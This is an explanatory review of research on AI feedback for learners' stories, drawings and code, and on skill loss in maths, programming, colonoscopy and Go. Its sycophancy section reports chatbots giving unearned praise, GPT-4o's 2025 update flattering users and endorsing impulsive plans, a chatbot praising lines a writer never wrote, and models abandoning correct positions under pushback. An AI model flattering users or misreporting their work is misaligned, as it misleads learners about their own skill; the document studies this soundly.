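Ye and colleagues tested only the scores that models gave, and a model could misjudge the quality of a drawing's lines and still make a useful comment about them. They also left out the commercial chatbots most people use. In *ArtMentor*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write reviews and suggestions on children's art in 380 sessions with five art teachers, and concluded that it helped the teachers. But the teachers first corrected GPT-4o's list of what each picture showed and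 then edited what it wrote, and a child using a chatbot at home has no teacher to do this.

In Liu, Law and Shum's 2024 study, *Chatbots and Art Critique*, two university teachers and two GPT-4 chatbots customised for art critiqued the same four student paintings, of plum blossom, orchid, bamboo and chrysanthemum. Five people with art degrees scored the critiques from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. The teachers scored higher on every measure, with the largest gap in how specific the critiques were (4.85 and 4.90, against 2.70 and 2.60 for the chatbots). OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4, so the size of the gap is out of date. The researchers chose the four paintings from 50 partly for their quality, so the study could not show whether a chatbot notices what is wrong with a weak painting.

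### Flaws planted in stories

In *Help Me Write a Story*, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) tested whether a critic notices faults by making three damaged copies of each of 326 very short stories. They garbled the wording of one copy by using software to translate it into German and back ten times, swapped two neighbouring sentences in another, and deleted a sentence from the third.

The Denise passage shows the effects of the last two. Swapping two sentences might make Denise put the second cup back before she has taken it out. Cutting the sentence about her brother leaves readers unable to tell who the cup is for.

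Eight models commented on all 1,304 stories, and three people rated each of 1,920 comments. GPT-4 did best overall. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.94 for being specific to the story, 0.83 for making suggestions that would improve it, 0.76 for addressing the story's biggest problem and 0.59 for fixing the planted flaw. The models spotted garbled wording more easily than a missing or misplaced sentence. A beginner using one of these models would therefore have received mostly sensible comments that often missed the story's biggest problem.

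The models were also poor at recognising when a story was fine. The researchers told them to call a story perfect if it had no problems, and GPT-3.5 did so for 43% of the stories. Only 29% of the stories it called perfect were undamaged, compared with 40% for GPT-4 and 25% expected from random guessing. Some of the damage was probably harmless, since raters agreed with about two in five of the "perfect" verdicts on stories that had lost a sentence. Even so, a "perfect" verdict from GPT-3.5 was almost useless for identifying undamaged stories.

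The human raters agreed only modestly on whether a comment had addressed a story's biggest problem, and hardly at all on whether a story was good enough to leave alone, so no critic, human or AI, could have scored close to 1 on those questions.

All eight models are now old, and the stories averaged only 62 words. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, 2026) reviewed more recent work and still described AI comments on writing as often generic and prone to miss the most critical issue. In one example story, two people find a stray dog, advertise for its owner, never find one and keep the dog. An AI given an ordinary prompt objected that it was unclear why they would advertise if they were going to keep the dog, although the story had explained this.

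Stahl and colleagues used the ratings from *Help Me Write a Story* to train small models with reinforcement learning, a method that scores a model's attempts and makes high-scoring ones more likely. They rewarded comments that were specific, addressed the main problem and would improve the story if the writer followed them. Both human and AI judges preferred the small models' comments to those from Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Flash. If small models can improve this much, part of the trouble with AI critique probably comes from how companies train chatbots rather than from what the models are able to do.

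Judges cared most about whether a comment gave the writer something to act on. That is reasonable when the goal is a better draft, but it favours comments that come close to stating a specific fix, which leave the writer less to work out. The researchers did not test whether anyone learned more from the preferred comments.

### Scoring a whole story

A beginner may also ask a chatbot how good a story is. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) asked people and a large open model to score 200 short stories from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities. People who post on a Reddit writing forum wrote half of the stories, and five recent chatbots, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the rest. The judges were not told which were which.

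Human readers rated the amateurs' stories 3.16 for creativity on average, while the model rated them 4.90. Readers rated the chatbots' stories about the same (3.27), but the model gave every one of them full marks. If someone asks such a model to score their own draft and a chatbot's rewrite of it, the rewrite will probably score higher, whether or not a reader would prefer it.

The model's scores also did little to distinguish better amateur stories from worse ones. Their rank correlation with readers' scores was 0.23 for creativity, 0.31 for amount of detail, and 0.01 for surprise. The model tended to give higher creativity scores to more detailed stories, while readers responded more to novelty and surprise. A writer who revised the Denise passage to raise its score might add more description of the kitchen and never learn that the second cup was the interesting part.

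This was one open model, and others may judge better. The 2026 survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* describes two tests. In a 2024 test, three early chatbots' ratings had almost no correlation with those of experts, who agreed only moderately among themselves. In a 2026 test on 200 stories, newer models reached fair to moderate agreement with people. The trend is encouraging, but a beginner still has little reason to trust a chatbot's score out of ten.

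### How approval can reward flattery

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by giving unearned praise. One source is the reinforcement learning that companies use to finish training a chatbot. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company considers many things when deciding which responses to reward, including whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

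Suppose the writer of the Denise passage sends it to a chatbot, which calls it "quietly devastating." She clicks the thumbs-up. Another day the chatbot points out that the passage names Denise's grief three times, and she clicks the thumbs-down. She can't see the fault herself, so she rates the comments by how they feel rather than whether they are right. If a company rewards the model for thumbs-up ratings, training will move it towards flattery even though nobody intended that.

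Something like this seems to have happened in April 2025. On 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that, among other changes, used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a new reward signal. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that the model was flattering people and endorsing their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and it began withdrawing the update the next day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company called the responses "overly supportive but disingenuous" and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

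In its longer account, OpenAI says its automatic tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' response. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the reward signal that had been limiting flattery, and that the new data probably made this worse. It gives no figures for how much each change contributed, so the clicks are a plausible but unproven cause.

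Chatbots still gave unearned praise after the update was withdrawn. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) tested newer models and found that the amount of unearned praise depended heavily on the subject. When people gave their views on moral questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised them more than they deserved in 42% of responses, GPT-5.4 in 54% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 68%. On economics and chemistry questions with right answers, Claude did so in about 1% of responses or fewer. Stories and drawings have no single right answer either, so they probably attract similar praise, though the paper didn't test them. Most of the praise was for the answer rather than the person, as in "a strong, nuanced answer", so it is easy to mistake for an assessment.

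A chatbot's flattery can also be inaccurate. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) discusses a writer, Guinzburg, who showed ChatGPT her work. It praised lines she hadn't written, and she had to point this out. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests checking whether the lines a chatbot praises are in the piece.

### An objective critic and a flattering one

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested whether people revise better with a less flattering critic, using 198 American adults and four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version was told to be objective, which meant pushing back on mistakes, holding its position under pressure and skipping unnecessary praise. Another was told to be mildly flattering, and a third to agree with almost anything. The fourth had no instructions about its manner.

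Each person wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They drafted each email alone, asked their assigned critic for comments at least twice, and revised it themselves. All four versions of the critic had instructions to comment without rewriting. Another OpenAI model then scored the drafts from 0 to 5. It was not shown which critic the writer had used or which draft was the final one.

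| Critic | Words added in revision | Gain in quality (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 14.65 | 0.337 |
| Ordinary model | 8.88 | 0.285 |
| Mildly flattering | 6.69 | 0.316 |
| Strongly flattering | 8.78 | 0.239 |

People with the objective critic added about eight more words to their emails than people with the mildly flattering one (plausible range 3 to 14), but the final emails did not differ detectably in quality. The extra words therefore show at most that the objective critic prompted more work.

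The experiment doesn't show that flattery is harmless. After adjustment, the objective critic's effect on quality could be anywhere from 0.13 points worse to 0.18 points better than the ordinary model's. The average gain from all the comments was only 0.30, so a difference of 0.18 would matter. The emails were also easy, and 64% of the participants described their English writing as advanced, so there may have been little to fix.

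The critics may also have been more alike than their names suggest. Every version, even the strongly flattering one, had a list of what the email needed to include and was allowed to point out anything missing. Benchmarks showed that the four versions differed in how readily they agreed with people, but Naveed and Fain did not report how much the versions' comments on the emails differed.

The experiment also did not measure learning. Each person drafted a second email alone after getting comments on the first, so comparing those drafts would have been a small test of learning, but the analysis covers only revisions and final quality.

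The approval ratings come from a separate study. In it, 200 other people used one of the same four versions to discuss three political questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics. On five-point scales, the objective version averaged 3.66 for respect, while the strongly flattering one averaged 4.47. The objective version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary model. The flattering versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary model, perhaps because that model was already quite agreeable.

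Naveed and Fain didn't ask the email writers to rate their critics, so it's unclear whether people resent bluntness about an email as much as bluntness about their politics. It's also unclear whether participants disliked the objective version's disagreement or its manner, because its instructions changed both. Still, people gave lower ratings to the version that held up best when challenged, so a company that trained its model on those ratings would push it to hold up less well.

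### Getting franker comments

The best-supported advice is to say nothing about who made the work or what you think of it. In the same research, Naveed and Fain had their models comment on poems, arguments and mathematical work, with and without a statement from the user. GPT-4o then judged which comments were more positive. In the table, which leaves out ties, 50% would mean the statement made no difference.

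| Statement from the user | Comments more positive, ordinary model | Comments more positive, objective version |
|---|---|---|
| "I really like" it | 94.7% | 65.2% |
| "I wrote" it | 79.5% | 64.4% |
| "I did not write" it | 45.6% | 48.0% |
| "I really dislike" it | 2.2% | 7.1% |

Saying "I wrote this" made the comments kinder, and saying "I like it" made them kinder still. Expressing dislike made them harsher almost every time, but that is just as much a matter of pleasing the user, so pretending to dislike the piece is no solution. Saying "I did not write this" made little difference, so there is no need to invent another author. The figures cover how often the comments changed, but not by how much or whether the franker ones were more accurate.

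Instructions to be objective also reduced the bias but did not remove it. They reduced the effect of saying "I like it" much more than the effect of saying "I wrote this". A beginner could ask a chatbot to judge the work on its merits, point out problems directly and leave out unnecessary praise. The research on school essays suggests that leaving out all praise may have drawbacks for some learners.

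AI comments and scores are more accurate when the model is given criteria. In *KidsArtBench*, models agreed with teachers more when they had the full marking scheme than when they had only a short instruction. For stories, Rashkin and colleagues compared a plain request for a list of comments with one that also named kinds of fault, such as poor order, unclear wording or missing information. Naming the faults raised the score for fixing the planted flaw from 0.41 to 0.51, but the comments became somewhat less specific to the story.

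Asking for the single biggest problem worked worst. Comments produced that way scored 0.44 for addressing the biggest issue, against 0.72 for the list with kinds of fault. Part of that gap is due to length, since a list is more likely to include the biggest issue, but the beginner then has to work out which item matters most.

Models made less useful suggestions about undamaged stories than about damaged ones, so someone who insists on criticism of a good piece may get poor criticism.

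Little evidence supports asking a chatbot which of two drafts is better. *POLARIS* (2026), a project on long AI-written stories, tested whether AI judges gave the same verdict when the order of two stories was swapped. Among pairs it had scored similarly, one judge did so only 31% of the time, while choosing at random would give 50%. Another judge was more consistent, at 52% to 64%. Stahl and colleagues therefore had their AI judges compare every pair in both orders and counted a preference only if it stayed the same. A beginner can do this too, but it only removes verdicts that depend on the order and doesn't improve the AI's judgment.

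Arguing with a chatbot is a poor way to check its criticism. When Naveed and Fain repeatedly challenged the models' answers to factual questions, the ordinary model ended up right on 59.6% of them and the objective version on 81.9%. Facts are easier to defend than opinions about a story, so a chatbot withdrawing a criticism after the writer objects is very little evidence that the criticism was wrong.

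## Skill gained and lost in maths, programming, medicine and Go

The strongest evidence on whether AI harms people's skills comes from outside the arts, partly because skill is easier to measure there. Maths answers can be marked right or wrong and code can be run, but experienced readers often disagree about whether a story is good. Most of the evidence concerns never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill. There is much less evidence of deskilling, the loss of a skill, and it comes mainly from one study of doctors.

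### A maths tutor that held back the answer

The best-known trial, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 students had four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's maths. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took a closed-book exam with problems that closely matched the practice ones.

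Only the practice differed between classes. Some students had their notes and textbook, and others also had a laptop with one of two tutors built on OpenAI's GPT-4. "GPT Base" worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, while "GPT Tutor" gave hints.

| Help during practice | Practice mark (0–100) | Exam mark, without help (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
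| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice marks by 48% and lowered exam marks by 17%. Because the average exam mark was low, the 17% drop was only about five marks out of 100 (plausible range one to ten), or 0.19 standard deviations. GPT Tutor raised practice marks by 127%, but its students did about as well in the exam as those with only a textbook. The hints therefore removed the loss but produced no extra learning that the exam could detect.

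The two tutors used the same model and looked the same on screen, but they had different prompts, which students never saw. GPT Base had a short prompt to help the student through the problem and follow the student's instructions carefully. The most common instruction from students was "What is the answer?"

Bastani and colleagues wrote a much longer set of rules for GPT Tutor. GPT-4 had to ask students what they had done and where they were stuck, and wait for a reply before helping. It had to point out and explain mistakes, then offer a hint, giving as little information as possible at first and more if the student still struggled. It could never give the full solution, and it had to ignore students who told it to drop these rules. When a student typed only a correct answer, GPT-4 had to confirm it and ask for an explanation.

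Teachers also wrote notes on every problem. One problem asked for the line that passes through the point (−2, 3) and is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The notes gave the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and the steps: find the slope of the given line (2/3), recall that parallel lines have the same slope, and use it with the point to write the new equation. The teachers warned that some students would take the slope to be 2, and told GPT-4 how to respond. If a student had no idea how to begin, they wanted GPT-4 to ask what the student knew about the slopes of parallel lines.

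GPT Tutor therefore differed from GPT Base both in withholding answers and in having the correct ones. When the researchers asked GPT Base for the answers, it was right only 51% of the time. Wrong answers, rather than easy access to answers, may have harmed students' learning.

Bastani and colleagues think copying is the more likely cause. On problems where GPT Base often used a faulty method, students using it did worse in practice but no worse than expected on the matching exam problem. Students reading the solutions should also have caught arithmetic errors more often than faulty methods, but both kinds of error lowered their practice marks about equally. Current models rarely get school problems wrong, so a student who copies today would get better practice marks and probably learn as little.

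Students with GPT Base did not realise they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam. The exam came straight after the practice, so it is unclear how much of the loss would have remained a month later.

Research on older tools gives some reason not to generalise from GPT Base. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' skills. They suggest that generative AI might be different because calculators leave people to compose their own thoughts. Composing their own thoughts matters a good deal for people learning to write.

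Some AI tutors also improve learning. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 194 physics undergraduates learned more, in less time, from a carefully designed AI tutor than from an interactive class on the same material. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that a model called LearnLM was as good as human tutors at helping pupils in British classrooms correct misconceptions in maths, although the trial measured only immediate learning.

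A beginner can adapt GPT Tutor's rules by telling a chatbot to ask for her own view of a draft before it comments, to start with the smallest useful hint, and never to rewrite. But she can cancel those rules with one message, which the Turkish students couldn't. The teachers' notes have no equivalent in fiction, because nobody can write down the correct version of the Denise passage.

### Hints and answers

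Other experiments complicate the common reading of the Turkish trial, that hints teach and answers don't. In the trials by Liu and colleagues, the people who asked for solutions and did worse afterwards had chosen to ask, and may have been less keen from the start. Riva and colleagues report that people who had used the AI also gave up on problems more often once it was gone, so some of the damage may have been to persistence.

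In Kumar's word puzzles, by contrast, hints did more harm than answers, probably because the hints came before people had tried the puzzles. GPT Tutor gave help only in response to an attempt. No experiment has varied this feature alone, but Ates's results also favour making an attempt before getting help.

Hints don't help students who can't act on them. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students in which Alsaiari and colleagues randomly varied the type of AI feedback. Students who got directive comments had about three times the odds of revising their work as students who got only prompts to reflect. This result concerns revision rather than learning, but a question that leads to no change probably teaches little. GPT Tutor's rule of giving more help when a student stays stuck is a sensible way to address this problem.

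### Professional programmers learning something new

The Turkish students were beginners at maths, but Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested experienced programmers on a tool that was new to them. They asked 52 Python programmers, more than half of whom had been coding for at least seven years, to learn Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that lets a program do several things at once.

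Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. One was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other parts of the program run. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution on request. Then, without AI, everyone answered 14 quiz questions on spotting errors, reading code and understanding the ideas behind Trio. Shen and Tamkin left out code writing because mistakes in wording are easy to fix with a web search.

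The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The effect is large (d = 0.74, p = 0.01), but with 26 people in each group, its true size could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

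Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| How people used the assistant | People | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 | 65% |
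| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Kept asking it to check or repair their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

People who used the assistant in the three highest-scoring ways averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people who had no AI. Those who used it in the three lowest-scoring ways averaged 33%. But the groups are tiny and people weren't assigned to them, so curious programmers may have asked better questions and remembered more.

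The bottom row matters most for AI critique. Its four people used the assistant as a critic that also made the repairs, not as a ghostwriter, and they learned the least and took the longest. The top row is hard to explain if a learner must always try first, because those two people had the code written for them and then studied it. They resemble the participants in Lira's experiments who learned from a rewritten cover letter.

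Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because its members ran into errors and had to resolve them. Programmers who work alone still get criticism, because faulty code stops and prints an error message. The message shows that something is wrong, and often where, but leaves the repair to them. So the experiment compared two kinds of help, and people learned more from the kind that left them more to do. Writers who work alone get no error messages. A chatbot that points out a problem without fixing it may be the nearest substitute, and they might learn less without it.

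Students show a similar gap. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who had AI help with 26 who didn't. The group without AI scored higher on a quiz, both straight after the session and later. Straight after the session, 85% of them could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48% of the AI users. As with the MIT essays, remembering a line is a poor measure of skill. The students without AI also worked almost twice as long on one task (11.4 minutes against 5.9), which could account for some of what they retained.

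All of this is never-skilling, even for the professionals. They had used Python for years and lost none of that skill, but they learned less about Trio than they might have. An experienced illustrator who lets a chatbot handle her first animation would likewise keep her drawing skill but learn less about animation.

### Endoscopists on the days without AI

The most discussed evidence on deskilling comes from Poland. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. All 19 had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

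At the end of 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen. It isn't a chatbot or any other generative AI. The centres used it on some days and not on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without it in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

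Margondai and colleagues collect several objections from critics. Nobody assigned doctors at random to work with or without the software, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop in detection. Patients in the later period were younger (median age 59 against 62), which would lower detection, but more of them were men (45% against 38%), which would raise it, because adenomas are more common in older people and in men. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found the odds of detection about 31% lower. They could not adjust for factors the centres hadn't recorded, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

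A more awkward objection is that busier doctors may look less carefully. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, points out that examinations rose from 795 before the software to 1,382 after it, counting those with AI (quoted in Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which would have helped to test this explanation.

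The objection that other measures didn't change is weaker than it sounds. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43. This drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.071), but it was about a fifth, as was the drop from 28.4% to 22.4%. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed level (0.062 and 0.063), but these are so rare that the study could have missed a fall of a fifth in them too.

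In reply, the researchers told The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, that the drop appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors. They were surprised that the centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest drops. This may be less surprising than they think, because a centre that has an unusually good three months by chance will tend to drop back in the next three, whatever software it uses.

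Even if the software did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Scientific American reports the researchers' explanation that doctors who get used to such tools become less motivated and less focused. A doctor can presumably regain focus faster than the ability to recognise a flat adenoma. Three months of data can't distinguish lost focus from lost skill, so the study is best read as an early warning.

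Aviation has a longer record. Margondai and colleagues describe research in which automation left pilots' physical flying skills largely intact but eroded their thinking skills, such as diagnosing a failure and deciding what to do next. If makers are similar, a potter who relied on AI for her judgements would keep her manual skill but lose some of her ability to judge her work.

The Polish software is closer to AI critique than anything in the maths or programming studies. It pointed things out and left the decision to the doctor, as a chatbot does when it comments on a draft without rewriting it. A practised writer might read her unmarked drafts less closely after a few months of having every weak sentence marked. A study of doctors with 28 years of experience can't show whether a beginner with such help would ever form the habit of reading closely.

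Trainee doctors also risk mis-skilling, or learning the wrong thing. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which medical students who read misleading AI explanations made less accurate diagnoses than students who had no explanation. The misled students' confidence also no longer matched how often they were right. A beginner who learns a bad rule about fiction from a chatbot, such as that every scene needs more description, could go wrong in the same way, and would have no equivalent of a correct diagnosis to check it against.

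### Go players and machines they cannot beat

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Within a few years professionals could study at home with programs stronger than any human, so Go shows what happens when skilled people train for years with a critic better than they are.

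*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analyses more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, a Go program estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program would have chosen. If the program's move would have given a 52% chance and the player's move gave 49%, the player lost three percentage points. A smaller loss meant a better decision.

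Go players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also played more moves that nobody on record had made before in the same position, and these novel moves became more closely linked with good decisions. The researchers suggest that the programs freed players from traditional ideas about good play.

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, studied about 750,000 moves by professional Go players from before and after the public release of an AI Go program. After the release, players made fewer and smaller mistakes, and their moves matched the program's suggestions more often. They improved most in the early part of the game, and younger players improved more than older ones.

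Neither study had a comparison group of professionals who went without the programs, so other changes in the game could have contributed to the gain. Some of it may also be memorisation, since early moves are the easiest to memorise. In addition, the players were learning from programs, and a program judged their moves. A similar overlap between teaching and marking probably inflated the results in Lira's experiments. It matters less in Go because the programs beat human players, so a player whose moves become closer to theirs is playing better.

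Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, studied tens of thousands of players on a chess website who could have a program analyse their games. Stronger players gained more from the analysis than weaker ones, and access to it led players to specialise in the same areas. AI can therefore add new moves to a game and still reduce the variety of play. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, found that early chess computers, which good players could still beat, helped people who had few human opponents to practise with. A person who writes without a teacher is in a similar position.

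Competitive programming shows a similar split by skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces doesn't enforce limits on AI, so the analysis relies on signs of AI use in people's practice records. Users with more of these signs improved more slowly, unless they were on the rosters of elite contests that ban AI. The likely explanation for this exception is selection, because only people who still learn while using AI can qualify for those contests.

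Professional Go players use AI in a way that few beginners do. Tournament rules ban the programs, so players must choose every move in a serious game unaided and can see a program's evaluation only afterwards. Ates's results favour these conditions, and a writer could copy them by finishing a draft alone and asking for comments later.

Writers don't have a critic as reliable as a Go program. The program forecasts who will win, nearly always more accurately than the player can, and it doesn't flatter. Chatbots have no comparable measure of a story's quality. They also learn largely from what people have already written, which may be why stories written with their help grow more alike, while Go players found new moves. The players in these studies had also spent their childhoods learning the game. Their gains show that a strong critic can improve an existing skill, but not whether a beginner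 who used the program from the first lesson would become as good.

### Writers and the skills they stop practising

No comparable long-run record exists for writing. The closest evidence is a survey of 403 American writing professionals, including journalists, copywriters and authors. In *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI*, Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld (2026) asked them how much they saw AI as a rival and as a collaborator, and whether they now put more or less effort into developing 21 skills than before they used AI. The skills ranged from finding a character's voice to persuading clients.

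Writers who saw AI as a rival reported more effort on every group of skills, and those who saw it as a collaborator reported higher productivity and job satisfaction. According to the abstract, collaboration also comes "at the cost of long-term skill deterioration", but the survey doesn't support this because it measured only self-reported effort, not skill. Writers who collaborated more reported, if anything, slightly more effort, and the difference was statistically significant for thinking skills. The four types of writer the researchers identified did not differ reliably in reported effort on writing skills. Attitudes to AI, age, sex and education together explained only about 6.5% of the differences in overall effort.

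The written answers are more useful because they show which skills people stopped using. Some writers had handed over tasks they already did well, such as proofreading. One technical writer no longer memorised style guides and used AI for consistency checks. If skills fade without use, deskilling would begin this way, though the trade may be sensible for someone who dislikes proofreading.

Other writers gave up on skills they had only half learned, because AI "can supplement the gaps". A business writer in marketing said, "I have spent less time learning new skills". These working professionals are describing never-skilling. Varanasi and colleagues found this more worrying than the loss of proofreading, with good reason. A chatbot's help looks most valuable for the skills a person is still bad at, but those are also the skills where practice would teach the most, and a beginner is still bad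 at nearly all of them.

Two studies of workplace writing measured how people performed without AI after using it, and found different results. Shen and Tamkin describe an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which AI improved people's Facebook posts, performance reviews and welcome emails, but the improvement disappeared when they did the next task alone. Riva and colleagues describe an AI assistant that suggested replies to 5,172 customer-support agents, who resolved about 15% more problems an hour with it and kept part of that gain during outages. The agents had seen suggestions for the same kinds of problem day after day, whereas Wu's participants had help with a single round of tasks. The agents were also choosing from a fairly small stock of good replies, a much narrower task than deciding what Denise should do with the second cup.

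## What learners do when they are free to choose

In most experiments so far, researchers decided what the AI would do, but a beginner at home decides for herself. She can ask a chatbot what is wrong with the Denise passage, get the fair criticism that it names grief three times, and then tell the chatbot to fix it.

### What people ask ChatGPT for

In 2025, economists at OpenAI and Harvard published a study of how people use ChatGPT. According to the American magazine National Review, users asked ChatGPT to modify their own text in about two-thirds of messages about writing, and asked for tutoring or teaching in about 10% of all messages. Most people therefore seem to write first and then ask for criticism.

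The two-thirds also includes translation and the writing of summaries and arguments, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary by the United Nations University. Requests to "edit or critique" a text made up 10.6% of all messages, which is fewer than four in ten of the writing messages (28.1% of the total). Even that category counts "What is weak about this paragraph?" together with "Make this paragraph better", although only the first leaves the writer to do the work. The figures also cover everyone who uses ChatGPT, including office workers tidying up emails.

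### From explanations to ghostwriting

In the Middlebury experiment, students had 35 minutes to learn about a topic and write an essay. In the October 2026 version of *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes used chat logs to classify how students used ChatGPT. Of those who used it, 61% worked with it but didn't have it do the work for them, 9% only had it do the work, and 27% did both. So more than a third had ChatGPT do at least some of the work, but most of those students also used it to learn.

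Students who did both handed in better essays on the first day than students without AI, and scored higher on the knowledge tests that day and a week later. Students who only had ChatGPT do the work did worse than the other two types on every measure a week later. Asking for a draft may therefore do little harm to someone who also asks for explanations. But the students chose how to use ChatGPT, and 9% of the users is only about seven people.

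The new version also changes some of the main estimates. The knowledge gain a week later is now 0.21 SD, down from 0.27, and the advantage in first-day essays is 0.34 SD, twice the July figure. This is the second time the essay results have changed.

In a small pilot, *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026) asked 24 students at the University of Minnesota to write a short essay on whether students should study what interests them or what leads to jobs. Eight had no AI, eight could send a chatbot up to three messages and got short, general advice back, and eight could use the chatbot as much as they liked.

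| Average for 8 students | No AI | Three messages | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay grade | 88.7% | 88.4% | 89.4% |
| Minutes spent | 22.5 | 27.8 | 30.4 |
| Messages sent | – | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Would submit the essay as their own work | – | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

Six of the eight students with unlimited access began writing the essay themselves, and most turned to the chatbot near the end. The eight also took longer than the students without AI.

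Christenson and colleagues suggest that limiting access, without banning it, may protect students' sense that the essay is theirs. But chance would produce a difference like five out of eight against two out of eight about three times in ten. The limited chatbot was also instructed to encourage students to develop their own ideas, so the researchers changed two things at once. They count the limited group's larger share of messages on major revisions as a good sign, but that category includes asking the chatbot to rewrite the whole essay.

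The pilot is a poor test of whether people move from asking for comments to asking for rewrites, because a technical fault left the chatbot with no memory of earlier messages. A follow-up such as "now fix it" would not have worked. No one wrote a second essay without AI, so it is also impossible to tell from the pilot which students learned more.

### Paying for hints in a logic puzzle

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) let people decide when to ask for help. They gave 124 American adults with degrees puzzles in which five clues fixed the order of six objects. Everyone worked alone for about eight minutes. Some could then request help during the next 20 minutes, after which everyone worked without help. Each request showed where one object belonged. A solved puzzle earned one point, and some people lost 0.1 points per request while others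 lost 0.18. The "AI" was a simulation that was always right, and its help was more like a specific fix than a comment.

Of the 82 people who could buy help, 33 never did. People who worked without help throughout, by choice or because none was on offer, placed 2.03 objects correctly per minute at the start and 3.86 at the end. Those who had bought help reached 3.42.

The researchers also fitted one line to everybody to predict how well each person would do alone at the end from their performance in the middle phase. It overestimated people who had used the AI by 0.22 objects a minute on average and underestimated the others by 0.15. The errors had to balance out because everyone shared the same line. If two people did equally well in the middle phase and only one of them had help, that person usually did worse alone afterwards. A teacher who judged students by drafts they had polished with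 a chatbot would overrate them in the same way.

People who asked for help may have been struggling already, so this doesn't prove that the help held back their learning. The random assignment gives a fairer comparison, but the evidence from it is weak. People who couldn't buy help improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects a minute, compared with 1.66 when help was expensive and 1.32 when it was cheap. By the usual two-sided test, a gap as large as the one between 1.95 and 1.32 would arise by chance about one time in five.

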